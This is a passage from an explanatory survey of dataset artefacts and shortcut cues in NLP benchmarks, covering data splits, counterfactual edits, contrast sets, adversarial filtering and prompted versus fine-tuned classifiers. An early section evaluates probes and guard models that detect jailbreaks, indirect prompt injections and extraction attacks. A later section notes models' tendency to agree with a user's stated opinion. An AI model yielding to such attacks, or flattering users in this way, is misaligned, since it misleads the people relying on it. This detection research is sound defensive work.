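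Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this criterion, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it ranges from 14% with a threshold of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts as in benign ones. A check based only on how well each feature separates the classes would have passed them. But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. A genuine sign of an attack that occurs in only one dataset would also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, since other features carried much the same information. These features therefore don't explain the gap between cross-validation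 and held-out scores.

### Fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its source datasets. None changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by more than two points.

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalising activations that reveal the dataset during training | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best separate the datasets | −1.75 |
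| Weighting items by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference on average. This suggests that the same directions carry information about both the dataset and the attack. If so, a method can't simply delete the dataset information and keep the rest. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better versions might still help.

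### Probes and existing guard models

Held-out scores also make comparisons between the probe and existing detectors more realistic. Fomin compared the probe with two of Meta's guard models, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard. For each comparison, he set the probe's cutoff so that the probe and the guard model wrongly flagged the same share of benign prompts.

| Detector | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction |
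|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

Jailbreaks are attempts to get round a model's safety training, indirect injections are instructions hidden in material the model is processing, and extraction attacks are attempts to obtain information it should keep secret. The probe detected far more of all three than LlamaGuard, but LlamaGuard did much better on harmful requests, its speciality. The probe beat PromptGuard 2 only on harmful requests. Fomin writes that the probes outperform the guard models on indirect attacks at matched false-alarm rates, but these figures support that only for LlamaGuard.

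The comparison is also not quite even, because Fomin retrained the probe for each test dataset with that dataset left out, but used the guard models as released. If the guard models' training data included any of these datasets, their scores are inflated in a way that the probe's are not.

### New splits that leave the cue in place

A cue can still work after a split if the split separates items by a property the cue doesn't depend on. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset in which each item contains a phrase that determines its label. Its makers held out whole families of items, and no family or exact text appeared in both the training and test sets. But all 114,321 test items contained a phrase that was also in the training set. The dataset's records had included this figure from the start, but nobody had read it.

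Splitting by date doesn't remove a cue that persists over time, as the publishers' house styles did in ISOT. A source-disjoint split can also leave duplicates in both the training and test data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the items in the prompt benchmark, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset, so holding out one dataset may leave copies of its prompts in training.

Sources with different names may still be too similar. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, studied classifiers that decide whether two texts have the same author. The usual test uses topics that are missing from training, so that a model can't rely on subject matter. But in a large collection of fan fiction, "Star Wars" and "Star Wars: The Clone Wars" count as different topics, so a random split by topic can put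 one in the training data and the other in the test data.

Their remedy is to keep only topics that are unlike each other. They represent each topic by the average of its texts' vectors and start with the topic least similar to the rest. They then repeatedly add the topic with the lowest value of

leakage score = (mean similarity to the chosen topics) × (highest similarity to any of them)

The second factor rules out a topic that is very close to one chosen topic but far from the others. With 70 topics chosen this way, the ranking of five models was more consistent across ten test folds, with an average rank correlation between folds of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for topics chosen at random. With random topics, the two best methods were almost tied, and either could come first depending on the topics in the collection.

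This split discards data, keeping only some of the original collection's roughly 4,000 topics. The number of topics needs tuning, because the improvement disappeared when Sawatphol and colleagues kept 100. With only five models, a single swap in the ranking also changes the rank correlation noticeably.

### Matched, balanced and reversed test sets

When researchers know the cue and can edit it, they can keep the source the same, using identical texts in every test set and changing only how the cue is distributed between the labels. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) did this for two tasks in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, which tests a method for removing a cue's influence at prediction time.

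In the first task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. The cue is the person's gender. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The three test sets contain the same 582 biographies, with the following numbers of men and women.

| Test set | Attorneys (men / women) | Paralegals (men / women) | Share of aligned items |
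|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 276 / 15 | 15 / 276 | 95% |
| Balanced | 146 / 145 | 146 / 145 | 50% |
| Reversed | 15 / 276 | 276 / 15 | 5% |

A language model changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender where necessary, and a second model checked the edits. Matton and colleagues edited equal numbers of texts about attorneys and paralegals so that traces of editing would not become a new cue. Each test set has the same number of men and women and the same number of each occupation. A change in score must therefore come from the new pairing of gender and occupation, or from faults in the editing.

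In the second task, a model decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The cue is a sentence added at the end, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the training data, this sentence followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The table gives the AUC for both tasks, averaged over six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters.

| Task and training | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
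|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, trained with the cue | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, trained on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Mathematics, trained with the cue | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics, trained on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics, no fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |

The score on the matched set is the one an ordinary random split would give. The inflation is the difference between this score and the score on the balanced set. For occupation, it is about 20 points for the models trained with the cue and less than one point for those trained on balanced data.

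Models can get similar balanced scores for different reasons, which the reversed set helps to distinguish. The occupation models trained with the cue and those without fine-tuning have almost the same balanced score, 0.793 and 0.789. On the reversed set, the models trained with the cue fall to 0.378, which means that they usually rank an attorney and a paralegal the wrong way round, while the models without fine-tuning fall only slightly. The models trained with the cue do badly because they rely on gender, while the others are mostly just weaker at the task.

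In mathematics, the models without fine-tuning are barely better than chance on the balanced set, but on the matched set they would appear excellent at grading, far better than the models trained on balanced data. They had not learned the cue from this training set, so they must already have had a tendency to agree with the user's opinion.

The reversed set makes reliance on a cue easy to see, but its score doesn't predict accuracy in most applications, because few will have a misleading cue in 95% of items. A model ranking based on such a set also gives the conflict items almost all the weight. In their experiments on sums of numbers, Chou and Hoang separated the two kinds of items completely, with 2,048 aligned items in one set and 2,048 conflict items in another. This gives the two accuracies in the weighted-average formula directly, so researchers can calculate the accuracy for any mixture.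 AUC can't be calculated this way because it compares pairs of items, and a pair may contain one item of each kind.

This approach works for an opinion or a person's gender because an editor can change either without altering the answer. It would be much harder to apply to a news agency's house style.

### Splitting by length or distance

Researchers can make the training and test sets deliberately different even when they don't know of a specific cue. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared several ways of doing so on seven language tasks. One split put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set. Another, which they call adversarial, picked an item at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, so the test items came from one region of the data.

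They then checked which split best predicted performance on new samples from similar sources, such as news headlines from a later year. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they mostly used the share of a random baseline's errors that the model removes:

r = (p − b) / (1 − b)

where p is the model's performance and b the baseline's. A model with 90% accuracy where guessing gives 50% has r = 0.8.

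Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. In one task, detecting whether two adjacent words in a sentence have been swapped, the classifier made 81% fewer errors than the baseline on random splits but only 45% fewer on new samples. The length split still overestimated performance on five tasks, and the adversarial split on four. For classifying news headlines, the length split gave a higher score (0.72) than a random split (0.68), while the score on new headlines was 0.62. Making the training and test data different helps only if the difference is related to what makes new data hard.

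On average, though, the deliberately biased splits came closer than random splits to the results on new samples. The mean squared difference was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the length split and 0.011 for the adversarial split. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets, or using several biased splits where that isn't possible.

The choice of split also changed which of two versions of a part-of-speech labelling program scored higher. One version had a final layer that chooses the labels of a whole sentence together, and the other did not. On random splits, the version with the layer scored 0.962 and the version without it 0.952. On new articles from a different news agency, the version without the layer scored higher, 0.930 to 0.927.

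New samples can differ from the old data for many reasons, so these results do not measure artefacts alone. Søgaard and colleagues trained a headline generator on articles from either 1994–1998 or 1999–2003 and tested it on articles from 2004. Training on the older articles gave clearly worse results, partly because newspapers had since switched from "U.S." to "US".

### Easy items in training, hard items in the test set

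Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, assume that nobody can remove every artefact from a dataset. They propose strengthening the artefacts in the training set and testing models on items where relying on those artefacts fails. They sort both the training and test sets into easy and hard items, then delete the hard items from the training set and the easy items from the test set.

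They sorted the items in three ways, each using a medium-sized RoBERTa model:

- **By confidence.** An item is hard if the model gave its correct label a low average probability over the course of training.
- **By partial input.** This is the same measure for a partial-input baseline.
- **By minority label.** An algorithm groups items that the model represents similarly, and an item is hard if its label differs from the most common one in its group.

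The training sets kept 79% to 87% of their items. Reif and Schwartz then trained a larger RoBERTa on the easy items, a random subset of the same size, and the full training set. The table shows its accuracy on MultiNLI and on QQP, the dataset of question pairs.

| Test items | Full training set | Random subset | Easy items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, all | 90.4% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| MultiNLI, hard by confidence | 59.9% | 59.5% | 51.7% |
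| MultiNLI, hard by partial input | 79.7% | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI, hard by minority label | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP, all | 92.0% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| QQP, hard by minority label | 73.5% | 71.8% | 31.3% |

The hard items are difficult even after normal training (first column), possibly partly because some have wrong or doubtful labels. The drop from the second column to the third is better evidence of reliance on artefacts, since the test items and the amount of training data are the same. On QQP, which has two labels, the model trained on easy items scored well below chance on the hard ones, evidently because it had learned to give the usual label for each kind of question pair. But its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by less than four points.

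The effect extends to test sets that other researchers wrote by hand. On the conflict items in HANS, accuracy fell from 56.5% after training on all of MultiNLI to 2.9% after training on only the easy items. When Reif and Schwartz put 20% of the hard items back into training, about half the gap closed, but even 70% did not restore the original accuracy. This fits the finding by Tu and colleagues that much of a model's accuracy on conflict items comes from a small number of such items in the training data.

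Two existing methods for reducing reliance on artefacts hardly helped when the training set contained only easy items. One gives less weight to items that a deliberately weak model can solve, and the other keeps only items on which the model's confidence varies during training. They raised accuracy on MultiNLI's hard items from 50.5% to 50.7% and 51.4%. Both methods work by emphasising conflict items, and the sorting had removed most of those from the training set.

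These splits need no new labels and no knowledge of the cue. But a developer would not use a model trained only on easy items, so its score measures robustness under an artificial handicap. The hard test sets contain only 13% to 21% of the original test items, which is too few if the original test set is small. Sorting with RoBERTa could also put related models at a disadvantage, since the test would consist of items that RoBERTa handles poorly. The average drops for DeBERTa and RoBERTa were similar, so there is no clear sign of this here, but a comparison between more varied models should repeat the sorting with a different model.

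## Rewriting, adding and filtering test items

A new split only rearranges the items already in a dataset. SNLI has very few hypotheses that contain "nobody" and have a label other than contradiction, so no split can provide a good test of a model that relies on the word. Researchers can instead edit test items, write new ones or delete those that a model might solve with a shortcut.

### Edits that reverse the label

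In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews from the IMDb sentiment dataset so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

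Everything the worker leaves alone now occurs once with each label. If an unedited part of the review contains an actor's name, for example, the name is in one positive and one negative review. In the original and edited reviews taken together, every unedited cue is therefore independent of the label, even if nobody has identified it. If O is a model's accuracy on the originals and R its accuracy on the edited versions, then

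inflation = O − (O + R)/2 = (O − R)/2

The table shows the accuracy of three models on 488 original test reviews and on their edited versions, after training on either 1,707 or about 19,000 original reviews. The linear model uses weighted word counts, and the LSTM reads each review in both directions.

| Model | Original, small training set | Edited, small training set | Original, large training set | Edited, large training set |
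|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 60.9% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

With the small training set, the formula gives an inflation of 14.5 points for the linear model and 2.6 for BERT. With the large training set, BERT leads the linear model by 5.4 points on the original reviews and by 27.4 on the edited ones, so the ordinary test greatly understates its advantage. The linear model beats the LSTM by 1.5 points on the original reviews, a difference of only about seven reviews, but trails it by 7.1 points on the edited ones.

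These figures probably overstate the effect of artefacts, because some edits keep a word of praise and change its context. One worker changed a description of the world of Atlantis from "is fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". A model that counts words will still treat "fantastic" as praise. The word is legitimate evidence, so the model fails because it can't interpret context, rather than because it relies on an artefact. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on reviews with the edited passages deleted. The remaining text should fit either label, yet the linear model and the LSTM still scored 58% and 60% on ordinary reviews. This is more direct evidence of artefacts, though the effect is weaker.

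For SNLI, the workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis. When they rewrote the premise, each hypothesis got two new premises, one for each label it did not have before, which made cues in the hypothesis useless. A model given only the hypothesis gives the same answer for both new pairs. That answer is wrong for both if it was right for the original pair, and right for one of them if it was wrong. An LSTM that scored 69.0% from the original hypotheses alone should therefore score (1 − 0.69)/2 = 15.5% on the new pairs, and it scored 15.4%. BERT, trained on both sentences of all of SNLI, fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on the new ones.

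Rewriting the hypotheses worked less well. An LSTM given only the hypotheses still scored 53.2% on these pairs, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label, so the workers had evidently put some of the old cues back. "No" was among the words they most often added when they turned an entailment into a contradiction.

### Contrast sets and the consistency score

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the makers of a dataset edit some of its test items themselves. A contrast set is a group of similar items around one original. In one example, from the dataset PERSPECTRUM, a model must decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement "School uniforms emphasize the socio-economic divisions they are supposed to eliminate" opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school.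 Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim reverses the label without changing the statement.

A model passes a contrast set only if it labels every item in it correctly, including the original. The consistency score is the share of sets it passes:

consistency = (sets with every item right) / (all sets)

For pairs with opposite labels, a model that ignores the edits has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. Random guessing also gives 50% accuracy, but 25% consistency.

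Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows four of the classification tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Original test set | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of a film review | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Stance towards a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
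| MATRES | Order of two events | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |

BERT's consistency on IMDb is about as low as its two accuracies allow (93.8% + 84.2% − 100% = 78.0%), so it almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly every pair where it made a mistake, it must have given both reviews the same label despite the edit.

Consistency depends on the size of the sets, so it is hard to compare across datasets. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would get every item right in 81% of pairs but only 53% of sets of six. The BoolQ sets have almost six items on average, including the original, and the IMDb sets have two.

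Researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, to check whether the edited items were harder or had doubtful labels. Their accuracy fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, far less than the models' 9.6 and 4.6. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so harder questions may explain part of the model's drop.

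Gardner and colleagues tested only one model per dataset, so their results don't show whether contrast sets would change how models rank. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but can't prove it has none, even if it scores well, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Who writes and checks the edits

Crowd workers took about five minutes to edit each film review for Kaushik and colleagues, who read all the edited reviews over four weeks and rejected about 2%. For the NLI pairs, three other workers judged each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The researchers paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, spending $10,778 in total.

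Gardner and colleagues prefer that a dataset's own makers write its contrast sets, because they know which abilities the dataset should test. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours. They recommend releasing the contrast sets with the dataset, before anyone has drawn conclusions from the ordinary scores. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, since the edits would then target that model's weaknesses.

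Editing can introduce new cues. BERT could tell edited film reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may also change only a few of the features that determine the label. An edited review may then still contain some of the original criticism, so it is understandable if a model wrongly labels it negative.

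The way people edit test items can also favour one model in a comparison. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) compares training on edits by crowd workers with training on edits generated by a language model. The machine edits led to better results on most test sets from other sources, but the workers' edits led to better results on test items that people had edited, probably because the training and test edits were similar. A comparison on edited items is therefore hard to interpret if only one of the models was trained on edits of the same kind.

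### Challenge sets

A challenge set, such as HANS, consists of new items written to test one ability or expose one shortcut. Other NLI challenge sets test logic, word meaning, or robustness to distracting additions and misspellings. Because challenge sets test abilities separately, they can show where a model fails as well as how often. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), a large RoBERTa model trained on SNLI scored 88.4% on HANS's conflict items for the lexical-overlap rule but 21.7% on those for the constituent rule.

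Unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary may also cause a low score on such a set. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and a model trained on them may never have seen sentences like HANS's "If the artist slept, the actor ran". A score of 21.7% where guessing gives 50% suggests that the model follows a systematic rule rather than making random errors. But it might use that rule only when a sentence is unfamiliar, in which case the shortcut would add little to its score on ordinary items.

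Aligned items in the same style provide a partial check, because a model that fails because of the style should do badly on them too. Another check is to train the model on some of the challenge items. Tu and colleagues' models quickly learned to do well on HANS this way, so they had probably lacked suitable examples rather than the ability to learn the distinction. However, challenge sets can have their own artefacts, as Le Bras and colleagues note, and a model may learn those instead.

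Scores also vary between training runs, as those of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models did on HANS. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random third of SNLI, its average score on the lexical-overlap items fell to 56.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points over five runs.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to using expert-written test sets as general benchmarks in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Experts tend to write items about phenomena they already study. These items are useful for diagnosing a particular failure but give a skewed picture of the task. The model that scores highest on HANS is better at handling misleading word overlap, but may not be better at inference as a whole.

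### How AFLite filters a dataset

Adversarial filtering needs no new text because it only deletes items. It removes those that are easy for a chosen model, on the assumption that many of them are easy because of artefacts. The best-known method, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of pronoun puzzles.

1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small random sample of the dataset, then set the sample aside. For SNLI, this was 10% of the training data.
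2. Use the fine-tuned model to turn every other item into a vector.
3. Choose a random part of these items, train a linear classifier on their vectors, and record its answers on the rest. Do this many times with different random parts.
4. Calculate each item's predictability, which is the share of these answers that were right. An item left out of training 40 times and classified correctly 36 times has a predictability of 0.9.
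5. Delete the k items with the highest predictability, sparing any below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

AFLite aims to find a subset of at least n items on which classifiers using these vectors do as badly as possible. Checking every subset would take far too long, so it approximates the answer by deleting the most predictable items in each round. Repeating the rounds makes the remaining items harder. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of SNLI items in a single round with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after full filtering.

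AFLite was first tried on artificial data with a known cue. The points lay in concentric circles, so a linear classifier could not separate the classes from their positions alone, but 75% of the points also had extra features that revealed the class. AFLite removed many of the points with these features. Afterwards, the linear classifier could no longer separate the classes, while a nonlinear one still could.

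The SNLI experiments compared three filters, which used BERT, RoBERTa and an older NLI network called ESIM. For each filter, models were trained and tested on the filtered data. The random subset in the table is as large as the training set left by the RoBERTa filter.

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
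| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Humans | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

Le Bras and colleagues regard the filtered scores as a more accurate estimate of the models' ability. They have some evidence that the filter removes artefacts, since the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. But human accuracy also fell, by 10 points. AFLite measures how predictable an item is without identifying the reason, so it may delete items that are genuinely easy, as they acknowledge.

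The table also suggests that filtering can make model comparisons unfair, because the size of RoBERTa's lead over BERT depends heavily on which model is used as the filter. RoBERTa leads by 1.3 points on full SNLI, by 9.6 when the filter is BERT, and by 5.6 when it is RoBERTa.

### Why a filter can favour one model

Filtering can distort a comparison even if the dataset has no artefacts. Suppose a filter model gets 900 of 1,000 test items right, and the researcher keeps only the 100 it gets wrong. Model X is also 90% accurate on the full set, but 60 of its 100 errors are on the same items as the filter's, so it scores 40% on the filtered set. Model Y is equally accurate on the full set but shares only 20 errors with the filter, so it scores 80%. Model Z is worse on the full set, with 150 errors, but it shares only 15 of them with the filter and gets the highest filtered score, 85%.

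AFLite is less strict because it deletes items based on the predictions of many linear classifiers. It still tends to keep items that are difficult for the filter model, so models with similar weaknesses should be at the greatest disadvantage.

### Eighteen models as filters and as contestants

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They used each model in turn as the filter, then evaluated all 18 on the resulting test. The tasks were MultiNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

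They adapted AFLite to filter only the test set. They trained its linear classifiers on training items, then used the same threshold to choose which test items to delete. The models being compared were trained on the ordinary training data, except for 500 items held out to decide when to stop training. The results are averages over three training runs of each model and three runs of each filter.

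Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on the multiple-choice tests stayed well above chance, perhaps because these tasks were already harder for the models.

The models' ranking changed from filter to filter. On the multiple-choice tasks, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. On MultiNLI and SNLI, strong filters distorted the ranking much more.

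Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of this. The filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or they may contain so many difficult items that every model is close to guessing, in which case the rankings should be noisy. On the most strictly filtered NLI tests, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, a score of 40% would have a 95% margin of error of 3 points either way, enough to move a model several places in the ranking. Under the second interpretation the filter does not favour particular models, but a noisy ranking is no more useful than a biased one for choosing a model.

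Nearly every model ranked several places lower on the test set it had filtered than on the full set. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up. The filter therefore penalised the model used to create it, as in the example with models X and Y.

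The labels are another problem. The five annotators of each NLI item agreed closely on those that AFLite deleted in its first round, but agreement on the items it kept fell as the filter became stronger. These items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the votes can't show which. If three annotators chose "neutral" and two chose "entailment", a model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong, though its answer is defensible. Such items have a disproportionate effect on model comparisons that use a filtered set.

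### Writing items to fool a model

People can also write test items intended to make a particular model fail. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where a person writes a text and sees the model's answer at once. If the model is wrong, other people check that the intended label is right. Repeating this with newer models makes the test harder as models improve. The NLI dataset ANLI came from three such rounds. At the time, leading models scored over 90% on SNLI but no more than 50% on ANLI's last two rounds.

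Kiela and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that the worst case is much more interesting than the average case. A system that people rely on in critical settings should also cope with users who try to break it. They add that artefacts make ordinary benchmarks too easy, and that models soon reach the top scores.

Bowman and Dahl agree that ordinary benchmarks are broken, but argue that collecting items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Adversarial collection and filtering can remove whole skills from the test because the target model already has them, so a new model without those skills would lose no points. A developer can also get the top score by building a model that makes different errors from the target model rather than fewer, as model Z did. One way to do this would be to avoid the target model's pretraining text.

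Bowman's later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, calls the resulting distortions "ranking artifacts". If a test contains only items that one model got wrong, that model scores zero by design, and similar models score low. A test built the same way from one person's mistakes would give that person a zero on a language task they can do well. Bowman concludes that a score on such a test gives no information about a model's absolute ability.

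ANLI provides some evidence of the penalty. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. In the second and third rounds, whose target was a large RoBERTa, most models scored at chance, but that RoBERTa scored clearly below chance and the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, so this evidence is much more limited than the filtering results.

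Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, respond to the concern that adversarial items cover too narrow a range. They collected hypotheses for ten paragraphs over 20 rounds in three ways: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. Each method produced about 7,000 usable hypotheses. They then trained RoBERTa on each collection and tested it on nearly 1,000 items that experts had written without a model.

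After the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After all 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The adversarial items were also more varied and had fewer artefacts. This is good evidence against the claim that adversarial writing must narrow a dataset, at least when the target keeps changing. It does not justify adversarial test sets, because the experiment used the items for training and measured the benefit on an ordinary test. Bowman also considers the method promising for training data and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

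The remaining disagreement is largely about what the score should measure. A test of how easily people can fool a model can reasonably concentrate on the model's weaknesses, but a test of how well it does the task also needs easy items, in roughly the proportion in which they occur in the task.

### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest precaution is to filter with a model that is not in the comparison. This removes the direct penalty, but the outside model may still resemble one of the compared models more than the others. RoBERTa, for instance, has much the same design as BERT. An outside model that is too weak can also leave items that are easy for stronger models. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose wrong answers that would fool a group of simple classifiers. BERT, which was much stronger and was given the full input, solved the dataset easily.

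Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, or weighting items by how many filters kept them. Either would spread the penalty across models and might make the rankings more stable, but would require more computing. Kiela and colleagues similarly planned to use two models with different architectures as the target for ANLI's fourth round. Using several models does not deal with disputed labels, because every filter in the experiment tended to keep items with low annotator agreement. Those items need more annotators, or a scoring method that measures how well the model predicts the split in annotators' votes.

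Researchers can also repeat the comparison, using each of the compared models in turn to filter the data. RoBERTa beat BERT on the versions of SNLI filtered by ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa, so it is fairly safe to say that RoBERTa was better on the difficult items these filters keep, though not necessarily on easier ones. If each model had lost on the set it filtered, the result would mostly reflect the choice of filter.

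Targeting known cues is better than deleting whatever items a model finds easy, as AFLite does. *Judging by the Cover* compared the two approaches on a truthfulness benchmark. Six surface features still separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite, compared with 0.528 after targeted pruning to the same size. Targeted pruning can miss cues that nobody has listed.

Bowman and Dahl suggest keeping an ordinary benchmark for routine use and adding occasional adversarial competitions, which measure how hard it is to find valid items that fool each system. Writers target each system's own weaknesses, so the test isn't built around any single model. But they have to write new items for each new model, and the result still doesn't measure the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

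## Comparing trained classifiers with prompted language models

A classifier trained on a benchmark's training set can learn cues that exist only in that benchmark. A language model given only an instruction and a list of labels (zero-shot prompting) cannot learn them. The cues therefore give the trained classifier an advantage on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data.

Suppose a cue points to the right label in 80% of items (aligned items) and to the wrong one in the rest (conflict items). A prompted model that doesn't use the cue gets 80% of each group right, while a trained classifier gets 95% of the aligned items and 55% of the conflict items right. The classifier scores 87% on the benchmark, 7 points above the prompted model. If cue and label were independent, with half the items aligned, the classifier would score 75%, 5 points below the prompted model.

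Xu and Gao's logs of failed AI agents are an extreme real example. Two small fine-tuned models lost nearly all their accuracy when the cue was removed, but the prompted GPT-4.1 was hardly affected.

A prompted model can still follow a cue that fits a bias it already has. Matton and colleagues, for example, observed a tendency to agree with the user.

### What else a training set teaches

Most comparisons use only matched test sets. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks of reviews, news and encyclopaedia entries. The fine-tuned models did as well as the prompted models or better. Artefacts could explain this result, but so could legitimate learning, because fine-tuned models can also learn from the training set how the annotators understood the labels.

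Fine-tuned classifiers seem to have a larger advantage over prompted language models when the labels need more explaining. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, where the labels are self-explanatory, but fine-tuned models beat most prompted models on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

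Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* On 46 English test sets from recent research papers, they tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for every permitted answer and needs no training, in place of each paper's own method. They counted Jev as a replacement if it scored no more than 0.5 points below the published result. Jev met this threshold on all 8 test sets where the paper's method had not learned from the paper's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had.

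Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls. In 18 cases, it was an annotation convention that is not clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan had no separate category for artefacts, although artefacts could explain some of the 11 shortfalls with other or unclear causes.

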